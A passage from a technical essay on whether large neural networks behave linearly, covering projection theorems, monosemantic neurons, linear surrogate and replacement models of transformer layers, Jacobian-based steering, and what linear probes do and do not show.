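a straight line. This holds even if someone who knows β picks the α that makes the relation as curved as possible. Approximate normality of most pairs of projections would not have been enough to prove this, as Leeb (2013), in *On the conditional distributions of low-dimensional projections from high-dimensional data*, explains, since two randomly drawn directions are almost perpendicular and the line relating them is flat. Leeb also showed that the scatter around the line is roughly constant. Steinberger and Leeb (2014), in *On conditional moments of high-dimensional random vectors given lower-dimensional projections*, extended this to predictions from several projections at once, with explicit error bounds for a finite number of dimensions.

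If the result applied to a network, most weighted sums of a layer's activations would be almost linear in one another, whatever the network computes. But the result holds only under certain conditions. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) proves that most projections look standard normal exactly when two independently drawn data vectors have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular. If the lengths vary, the projections are mixtures of normal distributions with different variances.

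The second condition involves the participation ratio again. For data with mean zero, the dot product of two independent vectors, divided by their mean squared length, is typically about 1/√PR. The MLP activations have an estimated ratio of 11 to 29, which gives 0.2 to 0.3, and this is not close to zero. When the ratio is this low, a few strong directions dominate even a random projection. Rescaling the activations so that all directions have equal variance, as Hall and Li do, avoids this problem. But their setting, as Leeb presents it, also requires the data to have a density in all d dimensions, which activations on a thin curved sheet would lack.

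### Why a trained direction is different

The larger obstacle is that the result holds only for most directions. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, a typical random direction has an overlap of 1/64 with the probe's direction, where 1 means they coincide. It picks up the feature at a tenth of the noise level, so its output looks normal. Only about one direction in six billion has an overlap of more than 0.1 with the probe's. A theorem that covers all but a billionth of the directions can therefore leave out every direction that carries the feature at a useful strength.

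Training searches these directions for the rare ones along which a property stands out, rather than drawing them at random, and the network's own training may have put the property there. Projection pursuit, the method in the title of Diaconis and Freedman's paper, is a similar search for unusual directions and would find little if all directions looked alike.

The mathematicians themselves warn against this inference. Dümbgen and Zerial caution that normal-looking projections do not make the whole distribution normal. Leeb stresses that the theorem cannot guarantee that any particular linear model is correct. He adds that more data may reveal the model's errors and that researchers should still look for nonlinear relations. A linear model may also be nearly correct yet predict nothing, as with the squaring units, because α·β can be close to zero.

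High dimension also makes it less informative to find that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. Some researchers have taken this as evidence of an orderly linear representation, but Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that even random concepts become nearly perpendicular when there are enough dimensions.

### Readouts that rest on few neurons

Premise (3) also assumes that many units contribute to a readout. Work from late 2026 disputes the long-held belief among interpretability researchers that most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so that reading anything requires large combinations of neurons. Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata, estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related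 ones. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata advises against treating it as precise.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password cracker and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist.

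If a property has its own neuron, a probe can put most of its weight on that neuron. Suppose a probe reads 100 independent neurons of equal variance and gives one of them ten times the weight of each of the others. That neuron then accounts for about half of the output's variance (100 parts out of 199), so its nonlinear response to its input remains a large part of the probe's output even though the probe combines 100 neurons.

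In practice, small groups of neurons represent some properties well but not completely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons usually performed worse than classifiers trained on labelled data. Facts seem to be spread across more neurons. In Part 1, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

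Two studies measured how many neurons a model needs for its predictions as a whole. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in these experts raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models and measured the share of neurons needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.

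So a prediction can draw on hundreds of thousands of neurons, while the readout of a single property depends on a few. The large number supports only the "many" in premise (2). The neurons' activity may still be far from independent, because the same text determines which of them are active.

### Other explanations for apparent linearity

Transformers can look linear for at least three reasons that have nothing to do with averaging. The simplest is copying, since the residual stream carries most of each layer's input on to the next. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that most coordinates of the stream keep their sign from layer to layer, and that their values in successive layers are strongly correlated, increasingly so with depth. This alone can give a linear model a high score. Suppose one coordinate h follows a standard normal distribution, and a layer adds

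u = 0.3·(h² − 1)/√2.

The best line predicts the next value of the coordinate with an R² of 0.92, but it predicts none of u, the part that the layer computed. As with the zero model, a linear model of a layer has to predict better than a forecast of no change, and scoring it on the change alone is more informative.

Copying does not explain all of that study's results. The mutual information between successive layers, which also measures nonlinear dependence, fell while the linear correlation rose. The paper interprets this as a sign that the layers systematically transform the representation.

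Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) offer a second explanation in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They argue that features are forced into a linear form because the network reads the stream through linear interfaces. The scores for the next token are weighted sums of the final vector's entries, and attention moves information between tokens through fixed matrices. Their theorem is that if a feature takes the same value in at least two contexts and a linear interface can decode it, then the relevant part of the activation lies in the same subspace in every context.

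The proof is that if the weighted sum w·h gives the feature's value, then only the component of h along w matters, and w does not depend on the context. But the theorem assumes that a weighted sum can recover the feature, which is claim (c), the claim that needs explaining. It does not identify which features have this property. MLPs respond nonlinearly to the stream, so a feature that only MLPs use need not have it. Earlier theoretical accounts had a similar limit. Lee and colleagues note that those accounts apply only to the last layer.

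The experiment is more informative than the theorem. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer, to divide numbers modulo 97. In one run, the model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 per cent. In other runs, the numbers ended up arranged in a circle, as is common for such tasks, and the probe succeeded. The architecture was the same in all runs, so the number of units cannot explain why the probe worked in some and failed in others. The difference came from the solution that training happened to find. This makes it plausible that a linear output layer favours solutions that a linear probe can read, though the experiment covers only one small task.

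The third explanation involves a different meaning of "linear". Very wide networks can train as if they were linear in their parameters. If θ stands for the parameters and θ₀ for their starting values, then while θ stays close to θ₀, the output for an input x is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f contains the slopes with respect to the parameters. Ahmed and colleagues cite such results among the evidence that many nonlinear elements can be less nonlinear together than individually. But the output can remain as nonlinear in x as ever. The function a·tanh(x) + b·tanh(2x) is exactly linear in a and b, and it saturates in x for all values of a and b except when both are zero. These results help to explain how wide networks learn, but they do not support any of the claims (a) to (d) about activations.

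### The best case for the analogy

The analogy is strongest for the noise in a probe's output. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the residual stream, but not the MLP neurons, to store extra features in almost perpendicular directions. A probe for one feature then picks up a little of many others. If these contributions are numerous, similar in size and only weakly dependent, their sum is approximately normal, even if the individual features are not.

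This would explain why a linear probe can be as good as a nonlinear one. Suppose the probe's direction carries x = a·z plus normal noise with variance σ², where z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The log-odds that z is 1 are then exactly

2a·x/σ²,

which is linear in x, so a more flexible classifier has nothing to gain. The same holds for the full activation vector if the noise is jointly normal and has the same covariance for both values of z. In this case the averaging result supports claim (c), but only because the feature was already in the stream as an added vector. It cannot explain how the feature got there or how later layers respond to it.

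The theory of coupled populations also gives some support to claim (b). In that theory, small deviations from the expected path follow a linear rule even if the path itself does not. If a wide transformer works in a similar way, each text has its own path through the layers, and small pushes away from that path have proportional effects. Averaging over more units might then extend the range of pushes for which this holds. That would fit the claim in the title of Nettasinghe and Joseph's paper that linear dynamics emerge as language models grow. However, it would justify a separate linear model for each text rather than a single model for all texts.

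## Linear surrogate models of a transformer's layers

If having more units makes a transformer respond more linearly to small pushes, matrices should approximate larger models better. Nettasinghe and Joseph found this trend in the GPT-2 family. However, calculus guarantees part of their surrogates' accuracy, and the way they built the surrogates accounts for more of it.

### Depth as time

Nettasinghe and Joseph treat layers as steps in time and multiply their Jacobians to predict the effect of a small push. To estimate the Jacobians for a prompt, they record the last token's vector at every layer and hold the vectors of all earlier tokens fixed, so each layer is a function from one vector to the next.

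In the one-number stream from earlier, each layer adds tanh(h). Over two layers, a starting value of 1 becomes 1.76 and then 2.70. The slopes of the two layers at these values are 1.42 and 1.11, so adding 0.1 to the starting value should change the result by 0.1 × 1.42 × 1.11, or 0.158. The actual change is 0.153. If we add 2 instead, the predicted change using the same slopes is 3.16, but the actual change is 2.29.

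In the experiments, every push is along a concept direction. Each task has two classes of text, such as toxic and harmless comments. The concept direction at each layer is the difference between the mean vectors of the two classes, scaled to length 1. The final score is the component of the last layer's vector along that layer's concept direction.

The surrogate compresses GPT-2-large's 1,280-entry vectors to 32 coordinates per layer. One coordinate is the component along the concept direction. To choose the other 31, the researchers averaged the effects of the Jacobians over many prompts and followed pushes from earlier layers forward, so that the coordinates cover the directions these pushes take.

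The surrogate then predicts each layer's gain, the change in the final score per unit of push. To measure the true gain, the researchers added and subtracted a push of length 0.1 at that layer of the full model. They did this for ten tasks: review sentiment (four data sets), yes-or-no questions, logical relations between sentences, toxic comments, and irony, hate speech and offensive language in tweets. They estimated the concept directions, the Jacobians and the true gains on three separate sets of prompts.

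The table gives the agreement between predicted and measured gains, averaged over tasks. The Spearman correlation compares only the layers' rankings by predicted and measured gain, while the Pearson correlation measures how close the relation between the two gains is to a straight line.

| Model | Layers | Entries per vector | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 768 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
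| GPT-2-medium | 24 | 1,024 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 36 | 1,280 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The surrogate is also useful for steering. Suppose three layers have gains of 3, 2 and 1, and we want to raise the score by 1 with the least energy, defined as the sum of the squared pushes. Pushing only the last layer takes an energy of 1. Equal pushes of 1/6 at all three layers take 0.083, and pushes in proportion to the gains (3/14, 2/14 and 1/14) take 0.071, the minimum. In GPT-2-large, pushes in proportion to the predicted gains took the least energy, or tied for the least, on every task. Equal pushes often took two to five times as much, and pushing only the last layer often took about ten times as much.

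### How much of the agreement is a discovery

Claim (b), that small pushes have proportional effects, holds for every smooth function, so the full Jacobians were bound to predict the gains well on the prompts used to compute them. The notable findings are that 32 dimensions suffice and that the agreement improves with size.

The low dimension is less surprising given that the surrogate follows only one direction of push per layer. In a 12-layer model, the pushes from all earlier layers can span at most 12 directions at any depth, however complicated the layers are. A 32-dimensional basis can represent all such directions in GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium, and most of them in GPT-2-large. If every prompt had the same Jacobians, 32 dimensions would therefore be enough for nearly perfect predictions in the two smaller models.

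Their lower scores probably reflect differences between prompts, which all share one basis. If so, the trend with size means that the Jacobians of larger models vary less from prompt to prompt, at least along these directions. Nettasinghe and Joseph similarly suggest that greater width and redundancy stabilise the Jacobians, but say their results do not prove it. Three models from a family released in 2019 are weak evidence for a scaling law, especially since most of the improvement comes between the second and the third. The trend also appears in the average over tasks but not in every task.

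The correlations don't detect some kinds of error. If the surrogate predicted twice the true gain at every layer, both correlations would still be 1. In some tasks the gain rises almost steadily with depth, so ranking the layers by depth alone would work nearly as well as using the surrogate. This baseline serves the same purpose as the zero model for brain signals. It would do worse on tasks where the gain rises and falls, and the surrogate predicted the shape well on those tasks too.

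The researchers also averaged the curves over prompts before comparing them. If a layer's true gains on two prompts are 1 and 3 and the surrogate predicts 3 and 1, both averages are 2, so the comparison shows no error. The surrogate can therefore match the average curve well and still predict poorly for a particular prompt.

Holding the earlier tokens fixed introduces no error in this test, because tokens in GPT-2 receive information only from earlier tokens, so a push on the last one cannot change the others. But the surrogate cannot predict the effect of changing an earlier word. It also predicts only the effect on the next token. In longer outputs, each pushed token becomes an earlier token for the ones that follow, so the earlier tokens are no longer fixed.

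The steering result does not depend on the surrogate either, because anyone can measure the gains directly by pushing each layer of the full model. But it provides some evidence that pushes at several layers add up roughly as the linear model predicts, at least for small target changes in score (0.05 to 0.2).

### A linear map that is exact for one prompt

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) constructs a matrix that reproduces a model's output for one prompt. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce that output. The paper is an earlier version of the one on equivalent linear mappings cited above.

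The construction works because many nonlinear steps in a transformer multiply a linear term by a factor that depends on the input. The activation function Swish, for example, is x times sigmoid(x), where sigmoid is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size. Attention multiplies the information from each token by a weight computed from the text. Golden computes these factors for one prompt, treats them as constants, and takes the Jacobian of the resulting function. Multiplying this Jacobian by the prompt's input vectors gives the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. This worked for Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and several other model families, at sizes up to 70 billion parameters.

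The matrix is exact only for the prompt it comes from. For example, Swish multiplies its input x by sigmoid(x), which is 0.73 when x is 1. Freezing that factor turns Swish into 0.73x, which is exact at 1 but gives 1.46 instead of 1.76 at 2. This kind of surrogate also gets the response to small changes in the input wrong, because the frozen version has a slope of 0.73, while the true slope of Swish at 1 is 0.93. The surrogate of Nettasinghe and Joseph is built to get that response right.

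A matrix that is exact at one input is also easy to construct. For any nonzero input vector x and any output vector y, the matrix y·xᵀ/|x|² maps x to y, whether or not a neural network connects them. Golden's matrix is more informative because it comes from the model's own weights. A few directions account for most of the matrix's effect, and some of them correspond to relevant words. When Llama 3.1 8B continues "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "Golden", the strongest directions in its middle layers include "bridge", "Marin" and "Oakland".

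In a pilot test, Golden computed such a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into a layer of Qwen 3 8B while the model processed a different prompt. The model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge". The matrix can carry a topic over to another prompt, but it does not predict what the model would have written on its own. Golden expects the correct matrix to be extremely different even a short distance from the original input.

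### Replacement models for circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, also freeze attention and normalization, but they replace the MLPs with a transcoder, which is easier to interpret. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In their version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with around a hundred active per token.

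The full replacement model replaces every MLP with the transcoder. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues restricted the test to prompts that the original model continued correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure does not apply to ordinary text.

To explain what happens on one prompt, researchers use a local replacement model. According to *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, this model adds the transcoder's reconstruction error back in so that its MLP outputs match the original model's. Researchers also freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators, so the input to each feature is a weighted sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. The only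 nonlinearity left is the threshold each feature applies to its input. Researchers can then draw a graph with a number on each connection and see which features contributed to the output.

The local model matches the original exactly, but this is no evidence that the transcoder is good. The match would be exact even if the transcoder always output zero, because the error terms would then contain the complete MLP outputs. The more important measure is how much of the result comes from the error terms, because the graph cannot show what causes them. In one example graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output ran from the prompt's tokens through features, rather than from error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share was 37 per cent. On a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph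 could not show why the model refused.

A graph built with attention frozen leaves out how the model selects which tokens to use. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to that token because it follows "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)" but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs are essentially useless in many cases of this kind.

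An attention weight depends on a product of features at the query token and features at the key token. A surrogate that holds the weight fixed leaves out this product. It can therefore be exact and linear while omitting an interaction that the model's answer depends on.

### Whether replacements respond like the original

A stronger test is to perturb both models in the same way and compare the effects. One layer after the perturbation, the effects in the local replacement model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The squared error was about 40 per cent of the squared size of the true effect. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, rescaling the replacement model's effect could not reduce this below 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent, so nearly all of the early error comes from the effect's direction rather than its size.

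The errors then grow from layer to layer. The direction gets gradually worse, while the size can become wrong by a very large factor, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is the cause, since in the original model normalization adjusts when a push makes the vector longer. The graphs are still useful for ranking effects, since one feature's influence on another in the graph had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model.

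In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Olah compares this problem to sorting algorithms, which can return the same list by different methods. A replacement can likewise produce the right outputs through a different mechanism from the original's. Olah suggests that matching the original's Jacobians as well as its outputs might help.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobians of single-layer transcoders with those of the real MLPs in Gemma 3 4B. At the layer they studied most closely, they found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. That is far above chance for such large matrices, but even with the best rescaling, the transcoder would fail to reproduce, on average, about 91 per cent (1 − 0.3²) of the squared effect of a small input change in a random direction.

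Almost all of the agreement came from features that closely match a single neuron of the original MLP. The remaining features had a similarity of only about 0.05. They were also less likely to reappear in a transcoder trained from a different random start. Of the million features in a transcoder trained on one layer, only about 22,000 reappeared, close to the 20,480 the MLP provides, counting each neuron's two signs separately.

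Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacements from the neurons, keeping only the most active ones for each token and passing their combined output through one trained linear map. The next-token predictions from these replacements were closer to the original model's than those from the transcoders, even though they reproduced the MLP's output less accurately. Reconstruction error is therefore an unreliable measure of a replacement's quality, because some of the error has no effect on the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski have only preliminary results for transcoders that span several layers, like those used for circuit tracing.

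### One matrix for a whole layer

The surrogates so far need a new matrix or graph for every prompt. A single fixed matrix that could replace a layer for all prompts would be a much stronger result.

In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) fitted the best matrix from each layer's vectors to the next layer's in models such as OPT, BLOOM and LLaMA. Their linearity score (essentially R²) was about 0.99, but it fell clearly when they subtracted the part of the residual stream that each layer just copies. They found that layers add only short vectors to the stream. If an added vector were a tenth as long as the stream and completely unpredictable, the score would still be 0.99.

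Linear fits are much worse when they predict only what a layer adds to its input. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) fitted linear maps to the MLP contributions in BERT, an early transformer, and the maps left 30 to 60 per cent of the contributions' variance unexplained.

A poor fit might not matter if the matrix's errors don't affect what the later layers compute. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) tested this by replacing MLPs with linear maps fitted on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table shows how much replacing one MLP increased perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. The table covers only five or six layers of each of the three smaller Pythia models.

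| Model | Units per MLP | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (without first layer) | 4,096 | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 5,120 | +0.4% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 4,096 | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 8,192 | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 10,240 | +1.9% | +513.2% |

Linear models can replace many middle layers with little harm, but not the first layer of Pythia-2.8B. Balogh offers averaging as one explanation for why the middle layers are replaceable. The activation function is nearly straight over much of its range, and the remaining bends should average out across thousands of units.

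The earlier theory does not directly support this explanation. The observer of the tanh population saw only the mean input, and averaging hid the details a nonlinear model needed. Here the linear map receives the MLP's complete input, so nothing is hidden. The nonlinear parts of the units' responses could still cancel if they differ from unit to unit while the linear parts add up. MLPs with more units should then be easier to replace, but the evidence is mixed. Replacement degrades GPT-2 Large less than GPT-2 Medium, and the median degradation falls with size among the Pythia models. But replacing the least affected layer causes more degradation in Pythia-1B than in Pythia-410M, which has half as many units per MLP, and the most affected layer of all is in the model with the most units.

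A linear surrogate can also make large errors on a few tokens even when the average rise in loss is small. When Balogh replaced the MLP in layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median rise in loss was 0.003, but for 5 per cent of tokens it was at least 0.45, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by at least 36 per cent. Knowing the token hardly helps to predict where these large errors occur. Tokens that needed the nonlinear MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles often did not need it in another, and the correlation between the two sets was only 0.04. Razzhigaev and colleagues also found rare, large errors in some layers of OPT-1.3B.

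Replacing several MLPs with linear maps at once raises perplexity by much more than the individual replacements would suggest. Replacing one middle MLP of GPT-2 Medium typically raises it by up to about 2.5 per cent. If twelve such increases simply multiplied, perplexity would rise by about 34 per cent (1.025¹² = 1.34), but replacing twelve MLPs raised it by 246 per cent. Each linear map was fitted to inputs from the original model, but in the combined model it receives inputs that earlier replacements have distorted.

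After four of its MLPs were replaced with linear maps and it was trained further, GPT-2 Medium reached a perplexity 13.5 per cent below that of the original. An unmodified copy given the same amount of extra training improved slightly more, by 14.8 per cent, which weakens Balogh's conclusion that the nonlinear MLPs in those layers had been harmful. A third version, which blended the linear map and the MLP in proportions that depended on the context, improved by 17.3 per cent. This suggests that the model benefits from being linear in some contexts and nonlinear in others.

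*ReplaceMe* (2025) goes further and replaces a run of whole transformer blocks, including attention, with a single matrix. Fitting the matrix to text from a task makes it work better on that task. Similarly, *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) reports that which layers can be deleted from a model depends on the text and the measure used to choose them, as well as on the model. The best line for the tanh population also depended on its inputs, becoming flatter when they spread more widely.

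### Valid at one input or across inputs

A function can have an exact linear map at every input without being linear. For f(x) = x², multiplying by 3 gives the right output at an input of 3, and multiplying by 5 gives the right output at 5. The function is nonlinear because the multiplier depends on the input. Similarly, a language model can have an exact matrix for every prompt, however nonlinear the model is. A surrogate for one prompt gives information about the model's behavior on other prompts only if the matrices for those prompts are similar.

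*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* compares 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, computed on different prompts, and scores the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but were lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, scores in the middle layers were around 0.5.

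The score compares only the directions in which the layer's output changes most, not the input changes that cause them. Suppose one Jacobian responds only to the part of an input change along a direction a, another responds only to the part along a perpendicular direction b, and both change the output in the same direction. Their score is 1, even though an input change along a has no effect under the second Jacobian. A layer can therefore score high even if it responds very differently to the same input change on different prompts.

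The paper also tests the similarity by computing one set of Jacobians in advance and using it to steer the model on all prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent, while a simpler controller with the same target but no Jacobians reduced it to 0.8 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-32B, the share fell from 3.7 per cent to 0.22 with the Jacobians and 0.28 without them. Both controllers measure the activations at each layer and adjust the next intervention, so they can correct for an inaccurate linear model. Steering therefore requires less accuracy than predicting what the network will do by itself.

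Some replacements fall between using a new matrix for every prompt and using one matrix for all prompts. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) replaces an MLP with a large collection of linear maps and selects a few for each token. At the same level of sparsity, this reproduces the original more accurately than transcoders do. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, reports preliminary results for a closely related method. The maps stay the same for all inputs, and the nonlinearity is in the rule that selects them. Predicting how such a model will respond to a new prompt therefore requires knowing which maps the rule will select.

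## What a successful linear probe shows

Unlike a surrogate, a linear probe only has to recover one property from a network's activations, h. Lee and colleagues define a property as linearly represented if some weights W and a constant b keep the expected error of W·h + b, over a given distribution of inputs, below a chosen tolerance. A probe that is accurate on new inputs from the same distribution establishes exactly this, which is claim (c). The tolerance has to be lower than the error from guessing, because if 95 per cent of texts are harmless, a probe that calls every text harmless is right 95 per cent of the time.

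A network may not use a property that a linear probe can read. For example, an early layer might write the property into a direction that every later layer multiplies by zero. A probe would read the property perfectly, but erasing it would not change the network's output.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show how the network computed the property. Let a and b each be 1 or −1, and let the property be whether they are equal. No weighted sum of a and b can determine this. But suppose one unit outputs a + b when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and a second unit does the same with −a − b. Their outputs add up to 2 if a and b are equal and to 0 if they are not. A linear probe on these two units is always right, even though the property depends entirely on the interaction between a and b.

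### Random features

The two units above had convenient weights, but a large number of random units would also work. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore argue that a successful probe is weak evidence about what a network has learned.

Let ψ_ω(x) be the output of a unit with random weights ω for the input x. Many properties z can be written as an average over all possible units,

z(x) = E[β(ω)·ψ_ω(x)],

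where β(ω) says how much each unit counts. A layer of d random units is a sample from this population, and a probe can compute the sample average. Its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest output a unit can have and R² is the mean of β². With K = 1 and R = 3, for example, 900 units bring the error down to 0.01. The network needs no training for this.

As with the probes for tanh(z) earlier, averaging over units that share an input preserves a nonlinear function of it instead of hiding it.

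R is small for smooth properties but can be enormous for others, so the argument does not imply that every property is readable at realistic widths. Kutluozen and colleagues tested an easy case in a simulation. Each input was a random point in a square, and the probe had to recover its two coordinates. The network had two layers with random weights and received only 256 fixed random cosine waves computed from the coordinates. A linear function of the coordinates explained 25 per cent of the variance of these waves. The R² of a linear probe on the network's output rose with the number of units and was close to 1 at about 100 units.

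### Predicting the activations from the property

Kutluozen and colleagues also run the regression in reverse to tell such a network from one that has learned the coordinates. The forward R² is the ordinary probe's score. The reverse R² is the share of the activations' total variance that a linear function of the properties predicts. Suppose a layer carries two properties and 98 other quantities, all uncorrelated and with equal variance. The forward R² is 1, because a probe can pick out the two properties, but the reverse R² is 0.02. The result is the same if the other quantities are nonlinear functions of the two properties, as long as they are uncorrelated with them.

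In the simulation with 1,024 units, every network had a forward R² of 1.000. The reverse R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for one trained to output the coordinates, and 0.99 when that training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Reading a property from a direction with little variance requires large weights, so the penalty favours networks in which the coordinates account for most of the variance.

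A network can have a reverse R² of 0.99 and still be nonlinear. On 2,000 test points, the network trained with weight decay used almost 2,000 different combinations of active units, whereas a linear function would have used only one. The network had learned to undo the cosine waves, which takes a highly nonlinear computation, and its output was a nearly linear function of the coordinates.

Their second diagnostic, spectral concentration, tests whether the properties align with the strongest directions in the activations. For r properties, it takes the r directions of greatest variance and averages the share of each that is linear in the properties. This worked less well in the simulation, because the untrained network's score rose to 0.71 at 1,024 units.

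The third diagnostic is to train a probe under one set of conditions and test it under another. Probes trained on points near the centre of the square and tested on points further out had an R² of 1.00 for the network trained with weight decay and 0.89 for the untrained one.

### Pretrained vision models

To test real models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, one underwater and one set in the American West. Every scene contains four people and two animals, and the probes were trained to recover their 12 position coordinates. The table compares each trained model with the same architecture at random weights (trained / untrained). DINOv3 and CLIP are vision transformers, and ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network. The ceiling is the highest reverse R² that any 12 properties could reach, given how the variance is spread over directions. "Other style" is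 the correlation between predicted and true positions when a probe trained on one style is applied to the other.

| Model | Forward R² | Other style | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.47 / 0.09 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.38 / 0.04 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.10 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
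| DINOv3-L/16 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.48 / 0.06 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.27 / 0.46 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.49 |

Training clearly raised all the transformers' forward scores, so random units alone do not explain them. For ResNet-50, however, the untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained one. A linear probe on the images themselves, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, scored higher still, with a forward R² of 0.995. For a property like this, a successful probe mainly shows that the network has preserved the information.

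Kutluozen and colleagues place the pretrained models between a random network and one whose activations are mostly a linear function of the properties. This is true if we compare each transformer with its own untrained version, but less clear if we compare them with the simulation, whose untrained network has a reverse R² of 0.2, about the same as the trained DINOv3-B/16. The scores depend too much on the inputs and the chosen properties to form a single scale.

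A high reverse R² does not demonstrate learning either. On 3D Shapes, a standard set of pictures of one object against a plain background, DINOv3-B/16 had a forward R² of 0.96 both with and without training. Its reverse R² was 0.11 with training and 0.67 without. The raw pixels had a reverse R² of 0.84, because colours, size and position account for most of the variation in such simple pictures. An untrained network that stays close to its input therefore also has a high reverse R². On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, the trained transformers again had a higher reverse R² than the untrained ones, at 28 to 36 per cent of the ceiling compared with 7 to 11 per cent.

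A low reverse R² is also not a defect, because a general-purpose vision model has to represent much more than 12 positions. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models identify the positions at least as well as smaller ones while devoting less of their variance to them. A direction with little variance can still strongly affect later layers, so the diagnostics measure how prominent a property is, not whether the network uses it. Kutluozen and colleagues expect interventions along directions with poor scores to work in familiar conditions and fail in new ones, but they have not tested this.

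### Features that a linear probe misses

Linear probes can also fail to find information that is present. The odd-or-even neuron was a small example, and the result by Garg and colleagues shows how the problem grows with the number of active features.

Suppose the activation vector is the sum of z_j·a_j over all features, where z_j is the strength of feature j and a_j is its direction. A probe with weights b_i then reads

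z_i·(b_i·a_i) + Σ z_j·(b_i·a_j), with the sum over all j other than i.

The sum is interference from other features. In d dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/√d in size. If k other features are active with strength 1 and all push the reading the same way, the interference is about k/√d. Keeping it below ε takes about k²/ε² neurons, and somewhat more if the limit has to hold for every feature in a large set. Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of directions does much better, which is why linear reading needs so many more neurons than nonlinear decoding.

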